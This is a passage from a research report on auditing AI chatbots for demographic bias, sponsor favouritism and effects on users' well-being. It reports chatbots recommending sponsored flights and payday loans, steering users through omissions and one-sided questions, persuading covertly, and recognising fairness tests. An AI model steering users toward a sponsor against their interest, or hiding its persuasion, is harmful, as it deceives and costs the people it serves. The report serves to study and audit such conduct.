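A tester can't correct for the order of candidates with a standard adjustment, because the direction of the effect varies between models. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) found that nine models overwhelmingly picked the candidate listed first when they had to choose. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four other models, and all of them were better at picking the stronger of two CVs when it came second. When the stronger CV came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time. In those two models, position could outweigh a real difference in qualifications,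 which is a problem for applicants from every group.

### Whether to allow a tie

Two applications that differ only in a name or group should tie, but many tests don't allow ties. When Chen and Xiao forced their models to choose, minority candidates appeared to win at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, less than half the 0.8 that the four-fifths guideline would require. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the time and the gap disappeared. A forced choice between equal candidates has to depend on something irrelevant, and in this test much of it depended on the order in which the candidates were presented.

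Allowing ties creates a different problem. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent models to rank four copies of one application under names of different races. The models tied all four every time, and did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties therefore show that the models noticed identical content, not that they would treat the races alike when applications differ, as real ones do. When asked, the models also usually recognised such requests as fairness tests.

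Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by disguising the comparison. They gave each model four applications of different quality and rotated the names so that every race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. No single request looked like a test of bias, but comparing many requests could still reveal differences between races. This seems the best of the designs for comparing candidates, because an employer might really make such a request.

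### What a null result rules out

In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency medicine, using 40,726 requests, and didn't find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

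Being listed first improved rank by an average of 0.11 places, or about one place in every nine lists. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so the evidence suggests that order mattered about as much as the names did and doesn't establish that it mattered more.

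Rewording the instruction had no detectable effect, though it first seemed to have a large one. With a reworded instruction, the models rated Black-named applications 3.01 out of 5 on average and White-named ones 3.43, but the researchers' schedule had put more of the Black names on weak applications. When they assigned the names evenly, the averages were 3.23 and 3.17, respectively. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that paired tests are meant to prevent exactly this error. They tried only two rewordings, both in hiring, and other researchers have found that small changes to a prompt can shift or even reverse a measured bias.

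A test that finds no gap may not be sensitive enough to detect one. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in their data and measured how much of each the analysis recovered. When the planted gap was 0.50 standard deviations, the analysis recovered 0.48. When it was 0.10, the analysis recovered 0.08, with an interval that included zero, so the method could easily miss a real gap of that size. After collecting more rankings for hiring, they could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 of a rank. In lending and emergency medicine, they couldn't rule out penalties as large as those in the charity benchmark.

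Roy and colleagues' study gives another reason to check a test's sensitivity. They removed required qualifications from CVs to see whether the models responded. MiniMax-M3's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the CV lost three required skills, but its yes-or-no answer was still "yes" every time. If a model shortlists people who lack the skills for the job, getting the same answer for different names is poor evidence that it is fair. Paired tests that use yes-or-no answers, including Gao and colleagues', would be more convincing if they also showed that the answers change when a qualification is missing.

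A null result can therefore support a claim such as "for this version, with these instructions, these names did not move the average score by more than this amount". It does not show how the model treats people whose group is signalled in some other way. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice, and signalled the user's race by a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and plain statements often produced one. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the direction of the gap depended on the cue. A chatbot that treats Tyrone and Connor alike might therefore still give worse advice to someone who writes in African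 American English.

### What else a name tells the reader

A first name can suggest age, family wealth or recent immigration as well as race and sex. Doris sounds older than Madison, for example, because many names go out of fashion. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their test can't separate race from social class. If an employer rejects an applicant with a typically Black name because it sounds poor, she has still lost an interview for a bad reason, so the test has detected a real harm. But it would be a mistake to attribute that harm to race, and a Black applicant with a different name might not suffer it.

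Using many names limits the influence of any one name, but it doesn't remove an association that most of the names share. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated their analysis forty times, leaving out a different first name and surname pair each time, and none of their main results moved by more than 0.02. This shows that no single name accounted for the results. Repeating the analysis this way wouldn't reveal a problem if most of the Black names also suggested a lower social class. To separate race from class, a tester would need names that suggest different classes within each race.

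Invented applications can also weaken these tests. Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve basic profiles for each field. Hoffstedde and colleagues studied hiring in Japan but had Claude convert American CVs into the Japanese format, so the careers described remained American. The comparison between men and women is still sound because both had the same CVs, but the results may not hold for ordinary Japanese applicants. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, warn of a worse problem, which is that a language model writing a separate CV for each group may make one applicant sound better qualified without being asked to. Copying the text exactly and changing only the cue avoids this.

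### Telling a model to be fair, or hiding the name

Employers who find a gap can try two simple remedies, telling the model to ignore who the applicant is or deleting the name. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried both with five models, 60 CVs and twelve pairs of male and female Japanese names. Without either remedy, the models scored women 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. When the researchers told the models to disregard the candidate's name and sex completely and not to guess sex from the name, the gap was still 0.14, and the reduction wasn't statistically significant. They tested only one instruction, so a better one may exist, but employers can't assume that telling a model to ignore sex will remove the gap.

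Deleting the name removed nearly the whole gap, which was almost inevitable because the applications were otherwise identical. The more informative result was that GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications in which a placeholder replaced the name, so this remedy for bias made the tool unusable for many applicants.

Real CVs contain clues to ethnicity and sex besides the name. Tan and colleagues took 100 CVs without names and added languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities typical of men and women from four ethnic groups in Singapore. The eighteen models they tested could nearly always identify an applicant's ethnicity and sex, and they tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking a model to explain its decision didn't reliably reduce the disparities, and sometimes made them larger.

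Most of the clues to ethnicity in that study were languages, which an employer could also delete. Chen and Xiao therefore gave every applicant the same language and varied only the prose about interests and community work. Their models still identified the right group about 76% of the time. With faint clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. But when the models scored applicants against a job description, any shared difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. A model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily use it, so evidence that a CV reveals names or ethnicity isn't by itself evidence of bias in hiring.

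Leaving the final choice to a person is another common safeguard. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI that preferred some races. Even when the AI's bias was moderate, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

Paired tests also miss group differences that arise from the rest of a CV. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) ran nine language models on about 10,000 real applications. They hid names and other personal details, and told the models not to judge by race or sex. They counted a score at or above the median as a selection, then divided the selection rate of each model's least-selected racial group by that of its most-selected group. The ratio ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and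 only one model met the four-fifths guideline. The researchers' own product scored 0.957, but they work for Eightfold, which sells it, and they chose the comparison.

These were real people with unequal qualifications, so the low ratios could reflect differences in experience, penalties for irrelevant details or both. Changing the names wouldn't show which, since the models never saw the names. An auditor would have to find out which parts of the CVs lowered the scores, and then whether those parts predict how well people do the job.

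## Tests for whether a system favours a sponsor over its user

A tester can detect partiality with a paired test that varies who pays the system's owner instead of the applicant's name. She keeps the user's request and the products the same, makes one product sponsored, and records how much more often the system recommends it than when it was unsponsored. She also has to work out how much worse off the recommendation leaves the user.

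Suppose 1,000 customers with identical finances consult the savings assistant. It recommends the bank's own fund to 50 of them when the bank earns the same from either fund, and to 450 when the bank earns more from its own. The bank's higher earnings therefore change the recommendation for 400 customers, each of whom will have about $10,200 less at retirement, so the average loss over all 1,000 is about $4,080.

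Chatbot companies now have a reason to please advertisers. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and extended them to 31 European markets that August. An advertisement can appear beside an answer without changing it. Most of the tests below instead examine what happens when a company tells the model to favour a sponsor.

### Chatbots with instructions to favour an airline

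Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had chatbots act as assistants on a flight-booking site. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before the user writes anything, to suggest prioritising the site's sponsoring airlines. They chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a bias towards one airline couldn't explain the results. The chatbot had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one that cost little more than half as much.

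Eighteen of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for help, and GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored payday lender 71% of the time.

These models were following a suggestion from the company that deployed them, so the test measures how readily a model gives up the user's interest when its operator asks, not whether it would favour a sponsor unprompted. Many travellers would expect some salesmanship from a booking site's assistant, but recommending a payday loan to someone who can't pay her bills is harder to excuse.

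In May 2026, Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Just Ask for a Table* on ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. The researchers also varied the site's commission and the traveller's wealth for GPT-3.5-turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by only a few percentage points, while raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 percentage points. A system that favours a sponsor can therefore cost one group of users much more than another.

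Maier and colleagues then added a short request to the user's message, asking the chatbot to list the flights in a neutral table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. The sponsored flight's share fell to 1.0% for the downloadable models and zero for the OpenAI ones. Most of the effect probably came from the instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, although the paper's title credits the table. That instruction alone cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%, respectively. Asking the chatbot to act as an independent travel adviser worked much less well, leaving the rates at 20.1% and 16.5%.

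A user can mostly undo the sponsor's influence on a choice between two flights by telling the system what she wants. This helps less when someone asks a chatbot about pensions because she doesn't know how to compare them.

The payday-loan result was worse in the replication. The OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that a comparison table wouldn't protect someone in financial distress, who can't shop around. They may be right, but they tested the table only on flights. They also counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against a lender would count as a promotion. After reading 30 replies, they put the overcount below 2%, but finding no errors in 30 replies would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

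The flight results depended on which language model classified the replies. For the same 1,000 replies, the measured rate at which the chatbot recommended the sponsored flight was 47% with one classifier, 65% with another and 71% with a third. A count of how many chatbots exceed 50% is therefore less reliable than it appears. When the user also asked for a table, the rate was between 1% and 2% with all three classifiers.

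### Agents that shop for the user

A shopping agent that works for the buyer has no instruction to favour anyone, but sellers can still influence it through the page it reads. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows, and attached badges to products at random. Consider a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time:

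| Agent | With a "Sponsored" badge | With an "Overall Pick" badge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

The agents penalised advertising and rewarded the shop's own endorsement, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they could distinguish an honest endorsement from one a seller had paid for.

Sponsors also pay for a better place on the page. By the study's estimates, the "Sponsored" badge hurt a product's chances of being chosen about as much as a price rise of 9% to 17%. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of the price, far more than was needed to make up for the badge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the move offset a price rise of about 17%, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Advertising would probably work well on the first two agents, but a tester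 who randomised only the badge would conclude that it doesn't work on any of the three.

How often an agent picks a product is also a poor measure of how much the user might overpay. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the possible overpayment by showing models two equivalent products, one with an added sales line such as "Recommended by audio experts". They raised the price of that product until the model chose it only half the time. In six of the conditions they tested, models chose the product with the sales line at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. The premiums that cancelled this preference ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. The experiment measured the effect of sellers' wording, but a tester could measure the effect of a sponsorship in the same way.

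### Shoppers choosing a book

None of the tests above involved human buyers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) registered their predictions and then ran two experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each participant picked a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

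Afterwards, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The last column shows the average share of their guesses that were right, counting anyone who noticed no favouritism as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
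| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference to sales of sponsored books unless the chatbot tried to persuade people. The warning and labels lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive, but its sponsored books still sold nearly twice as often as those on the search page. Few participants noticed the steering, so a company that relied on complaints to detect it would receive very few.

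Salvi and colleagues tested whether participants valued the books they had chosen by offering each of them $1 instead. Across conditions, 30% to 39% kept the book, and none of the differences between conditions was statistically significant. The researchers infer that the chatbots had created real interest in the books, since people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money more readily.

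This is some evidence that persuaded buyers were content, but it is a coarse measure. A buyer would have kept her book whether it was worth $5 or $2 to her. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice, but it couldn't measure the harm a sponsor does by paying to promote an inferior product.

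The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, equivalent to roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. The books had not changed, so the participants who now gave theirs up either doubted their reasons for choosing it or resented the manipulation. As with the AI assistant that made Alice content with her diet, the result depends on whether the tester asks before or after the user learns what happened.

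### Savers choosing a fund

In an experiment at the University of Bayreuth, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*) avoided the problem of deciding which product was better by giving participants a choice between two virtual funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%.

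Someone investing 50 units a period does better with the first fund, where she keeps the equivalent of (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units after both fees, compared with (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 in the second. Someone investing 100 units does better with the second fund, where she keeps 91.2 rather than 89.2. The index multiplies both results by the same amount, so which fund is better for a given saver doesn't depend on how the market performs or how she feels about risk.

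Among participants who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Other participants first consulted an adviser with a randomly assigned fund to promote. Depending on the group, the adviser was either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a person who would earn a commission if the participant chose that fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
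|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the saver's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The same chatbot could therefore prevent or cause many mistakes, depending on one instruction. It swayed people more than lay advisers did. It also appeared to sway them more than professionals did, but this is less certain because only 200 savers consulted a professional. Competence gave savers limited protection. Among those investing 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but only 48.4% did after talking to a chatbot that had no stated owner and promoted the worse fund.

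Savers who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but this made no significant difference. They didn't know which fund earned the bonus, so they couldn't tell in which direction to correct the advice. A fuller disclosure might work better, though labels identifying the sponsored products in the book experiment didn't clearly help either.

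Savers' satisfaction ratings were a weak sign of bad advice. When the chatbot had no stated owner, savers rated advice promoting the better fund 4.08 out of 5 and advice promoting the worse one 3.75. The stakes were low, since the game paid a few pounds and the wrong fund cost the savers in the examples about 2% of their investment. People might check fees more carefully before choosing a real pension, though real charges are often harder to compare.

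### Accurate answers that still steer

Each Bayreuth fund had one fee lower than the other's, so a chatbot could argue for either fund by mentioning only the fee that favoured it. Every sentence would be accurate, so a tester who looked for false statements would find nothing wrong.

A chatbot can also steer users toward a sponsor's product through the questions it asks. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) simulated a shopper choosing between two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair was more comfortable, the two had equal battery life, and the rival was much better on a third feature. The chatbot asked whether comfort or battery life mattered more. A shopper who cared most about comfort would say comfort, but so would one who cared most about the third feature and put comfort second. The recommending program received the same answer from both and chose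 the sponsored pair for both. By Li's scoring, the sponsored pair was worth 0.80 to the first shopper and the rival 0.53. For the second shopper, the sponsored pair was worth 0.53 and the rival 0.76.

An auditor who reads the conversation can't tell whether the shopper was steered, because the recommendation follows from the shopper's answer and the program that made it didn't know who the sponsor was. Across 40 simulated cases, one-sided questions raised the sponsored product's share from 40% to 70%. They made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none. An automated judge checked 20 of these conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. It also found that the question had not covered the main difference between the products in any of the 20. An auditor can therefore catch this steering by examining the questions as well as the answers.

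Li had explicitly told the chatbot to leave out the rival's strength. Telling it only that the platform would benefit from one product changed none of the choices. The study shows that a company could steer choices this way, but doesn't suggest that any company does.

Omissions are harder to count than false statements, because someone has to judge what the chatbot should have mentioned. In another of the flight tests, the user asked to book a non-sponsored airline and the chatbot could bring up a sponsored alternative. Maier and colleagues used two models to check the same 1,000 replies. One classified 33% of them as hiding the sponsorship, and the other only 5%.

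A small bias toward a sponsor may not show in any single conversation. Suppose a chatbot recommends a sponsor's phone to 52% of users instead of 50%. Over a million conversations, that is 20,000 extra recommendations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester would need nearly 10,000 conversations with the sponsorship and as many without it.

Outsiders usually can't switch a sponsorship off in a commercial product, and the answers vary even when the question is the same. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the system, the answers differed in whether they called any product the best. For the same question, ChatGPT's public website and its developer interface shared only 12% of the websites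 they cited. A test for sponsor favouritism run through the developer interface may therefore miss what customers see.

Experiments with people have tested open and concealed persuasion towards a product, but only within one session. The evidence on one-sided questions comes only from simulated shoppers. None of these experiments followed one person through many conversations, so they don't show whether a chatbot could make a brand feel familiar by mentioning it now and then.

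### A legal duty of loyalty

Long before chatbots, courts had to deal with people whose loyalty couldn't be observed directly. A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to act for another person's benefit, such as a trustee or a lawyer. The client usually can't judge the fiduciary's work by its results. Suppose an adviser favours shares in companies that pay him, which lowers a client's returns by 1 percentage point a year, while luck moves her returns about 5 points above or below the market in a typical year. She would need around 100 years of returns before the shortfall was twice the uncertainty in her average return.

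Fiduciary law therefore restricts the conflict of interest itself. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market in trust for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, though nobody had shown he had acted dishonestly. The judge reasoned that if trustees could keep such leases, few would ever be renewed for the children. Because a court can't observe how hard a trustee tried to renew a lease for the child, the rule depends on who ended up with it.

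Legal scholars have proposed extending this duty to technology. Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies that collect people's data should owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued that developers should design AI systems to be loyal to their users, as human professionals are supposed to be. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal in 2019 because a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit from practices that a duty to users would forbid.

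Existing law already covers some financial advice from chatbots. Greubel and colleagues explain that American investment advisers owe fiduciary duties whether or not they use AI. Brokers must follow a separate rule, which they can't satisfy by disclosure alone. According to the SEC, recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products isn't in a customer's best interest. European law forbids firms from giving staff incentives to recommend one investment when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a comparable limit applies to programming a chatbot to favour a product. They also propose that a firm should not recommend a product that is worse in every outcome than an available equivalent unless it documents a client-specific reason. An auditor could check compliance from the firm's records without knowing anyone's motives.

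Fiduciary law traditionally lets a client consent to a conflict of interest after being fully informed. This is the weakest part of the fiduciary model for chatbots, because in the experiments with books and funds, people who knew about a commercial interest followed the advice almost as often as those who didn't. A ban on the payment, or on the instruction to favour a product, wouldn't depend on the user's vigilance.

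An adviser with no conflict of interest may still be wrong. Greubel and colleagues cite research by Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero (2021), which found that financial advisers may put their own money into the same costly products they recommend to clients. Taking away such an adviser's commission wouldn't change his beliefs, so his clients would go on paying too much.

The usual reply is that loyalty isn't meant to guarantee good advice, because the law covers competence under a separate duty of care. A tester can check competence directly by giving the adviser problems with known answers. An adviser with no stake in a mistake also has less reason to defend it when someone points it out. In the Bayreuth experiment, GPT-5 mini answered correctly 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better, so the harm came from the instruction to promote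 the worse fund, not from a lack of competence.

The reply works well where mistakes are discovered, as they are with fund charges, but less well when a whole profession makes the same mistake and software learns it from the profession's records. A duty of loyalty would stop a bank from paying its assistant's developers to favour the bank's own fund. It would not help the women whom the charity's assistant advised to keep their money in cash, because nobody was profiting from that advice.

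## Trials that follow users for weeks or months

The experiments with books and funds ended within a single session, so they measured what a chatbot persuaded people to choose, not how their lives went afterwards. Researchers have to contact people again later to find out whether advice leaves them better off.

### Twenty minutes of personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, ran a trial of this kind in July 2025 (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited 2,302 adults who broadly represented the UK population. Each participant chose to discuss health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation, mood and well-being. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

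In eight of the conditions, GPT-4o gave advice on the chosen topic. These covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps or general guidance, and whether the model received the participant's personal details and answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. Everyone repeated the questionnaires right afterwards. Two to three weeks later, about 95% answered them again and said whether they had followed any advice.

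Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it. Giving the model personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two settings made no clear difference. These rates are self-reported, and someone the chatbot told to exercise more could answer yes after one walk.

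The researchers combined the questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the scores of people who had discussed a problem had fallen by 0.09 relative to the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about that problem. Two to three weeks later the difference had narrowed to 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. Scores of this type usually have a standard deviation near 1, so the result is consistent with at most a very small average benefit from personal advice over a chat about hobbies.

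People who followed the personal advice improved more than people who ignored it, by 0.11 at the follow-up. This doesn't show that the advice worked, because people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The gap was larger in the hobby group, at 0.17.

### What a chat about hobbies can and cannot show

Comparing the advice groups with the hobby group separates the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of spending 20 minutes with a chatbot. Everyone used the same model for the same length of time, so if the advice groups had done better, the researchers could have credited the personal advice.

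Every participant talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show how talking to it compares with not talking to it. If both kinds of chat had raised well-being equally, the difference between the groups would still have been zero. Both groups ended roughly where they had started, which makes a large lasting effect less likely, but nobody knows how the same people would have felt that July without a chatbot.

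The control group, which chatted about hobbies, also received advice. GPT-4o made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange in these chats, and most people reported following them. A man who took up running again because the chatbot encouraged him would count as a control, even though the advice may have helped him.

The participants also had a safer chatbot than the public did. A second model screened GPT-4o's messages and had it rewrite any that looked harmful. The researchers later judged that 0.09% of the messages were potentially harmful, and that without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one.

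### Trials with and without a benefit

Two other trials found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone, with American students. After six weeks, students given the app reported more positive feelings than students on a waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations, and their loneliness had fallen faster. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot that spends about 20 minutes helping people question painful beliefs about a past relationship. A week later, distress had fallen 0.70 standard deviations more among its users than among people who only answered surveys. After about a month, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations.

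Three trials found little effect. Guingrich and Graziano (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025) asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The groups didn't differ in loneliness or social health. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (*When LLMs Can't Help*, 2025) added a language model to a simple diet-coaching chatbot and saw no consistent improvement in what people ate or how they felt. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) compared ordinary chatbots with ones that had information about their users. The information didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions.

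| Trial | Compared with | Length | People at start and end | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Chat about a hobby | One session, then 2–3 weeks | 2,302; 2,190 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting list | Six weeks | 486; 74% and 70% of the two groups | Team including two employees of the app's maker and a shareholder |
| Menzel and colleagues | Surveys only | One session, then 7 and about 36 days | 254; 171 at a week, 173 at a month | The chatbot's designers, at two universities |
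| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 21 days | 183; 155 | Princeton University |
| Li and colleagues | The chatbot without a language model | Seven weeks | 87; 81 | Four universities |
| Akbulut and colleagues | The chatbot without personal information | Five days | 1,107 after day one; 999 | Google DeepMind, which develops chatbots |

The two trials that found a benefit compared their chatbot with nothing, while the other four compared theirs with another activity or chatbot. The difference could explain the pattern, because people who receive a well-being app know its purpose and may expect to feel better, or may give the answers they think the researchers want. Menzel and colleagues also showed the chatbot's users a "breakup recovery score", which the control group never saw.

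There are other explanations. Both successful chatbots draw on psychologists' methods, whereas Replika is a general companion. People with a stake in those chatbots also ran their trials. Six trials can't separate these explanations, but a company could test the first by comparing its app with an equally friendly chatbot without the exercises.

Comparing a chatbot with nothing is reasonable for someone whose only alternative is no help at all, and it also shows how much people recover by themselves. In the breakup trial, people began with about 36 points on a distress scale. After a month, scores had fallen by 9.8 points among the chatbot's users and by 7.3 points among people who only answered surveys. About three-quarters of the users' improvement would therefore probably have happened anyway. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited all of it to the chatbot.

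A trial's result also depends on when the last survey is taken. The lead of the chatbot's users shrank from 5.6 points after a week to 2.6 after a month, mainly because the others were catching up. If the groups are level after three months, a trial that measures distress only then will show no benefit, even though the chatbot gave people several easier weeks. Advice to save for retirement could produce the opposite pattern, since the customer gives up spending now and benefits decades later.

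The trials that found little are also weak evidence of no effect, because they were small. The Replika trial ended with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other. With groups that size, a simple comparison of final scores had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or larger, so the trial could easily have missed an effect the size of Flourish's. In the nutrition trial, which had 26 to 28 people per group, the effect would have had to be about 0.75 standard deviations or larger. One of that trial's 18 comparisons of energy and nutrient intake was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce.

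The DeepMind trial was larger, but its main outcomes, such as closeness and willingness to share personal information, don't measure whether anyone's life improved. Worryingly, after five days of asking a chatbot for relationship advice, people in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking friends or experts for advice than they had before. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether this change would have happened without one.

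### People who drop out

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but people who dislike a product or get no benefit from it may leave. Researchers often check whether similar numbers dropped out of each group, as they did in these trials. This check helps, but it can't establish that the people who remain in each group are still comparable.

Suppose 100 people get an app that has no effect and another 100 get no app. In each group, half would improve by 2 points anyway and half would stay the same, so the average improvement is 1 point in both. Thirty people then leave each group. In the control group they leave at random, and the average stays at about 1. In the app group, all 30 are people who hadn't improved and blamed the app. The remaining 70 include all 50 who improved, so their average is 100 ÷ 70, or about 1.4. The app seems to work, even though the drop-out rates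 are identical.

Cachia and colleagues lost more than a quarter of their students by week six, and Menzel and colleagues lost a third of their participants by day seven. Both used statistical models that keep the early answers of people who later leave, but these models give the right result only if the answers already collected account for who drops out. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge they may have overstated the benefit if people left because the chatbot hadn't helped. Their one-month survey went only to people who had completed the first day, so it left out anyone who had abandoned the conversation.

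The UK trial had much less of this problem. It paid people a higher hourly rate for the second session than for the first, and lost only about one person in twenty.

### Whether a model's knowledge reaches its user

An adviser can know the right answer and still fail to help. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,300 people. Doctors wrote scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. One group used a language model, and the control group used their usual methods, such as online searches or their own judgment.

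The people with a language model made no better decisions than the control group, although such models do very well on standard tests of medical knowledge. The researchers identified three reasons. People often didn't know which details to give, small changes in how they asked could produce very different answers, and the models gave a mix of good and bad information that users struggled to tell apart.

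Testing an adviser on problems with known answers therefore checks only part of its competence. A tester also needs ordinary people to ask the questions and act on the replies. The new mother may mention that she is tired but not that she is out of breath, whereas an exam question would include both facts.

The scenarios had known best answers, so the researchers could judge decisions directly, unlike in the UK trial of personal advice. But the participants were imagining someone else's symptoms. A person with a real headache can notice new details when a chatbot asks about them, and has more reason to read the reply carefully. The trial also ended with the participants' decisions, so it didn't measure anyone's later health.

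### A year with companion chatbots

None of these trials lasted longer than seven weeks. In a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented personas such as fictional characters and romantic partners. About 12 months later, 439 of them (37%) answered a second survey.

These people had chosen the product themselves and used it as they liked, so the survey could show how use develops over a year. A three-week trial that pays people to talk to Replika can't show this. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using Character.AI. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described some form of companionship with chatbots rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and share personal information a year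 later.

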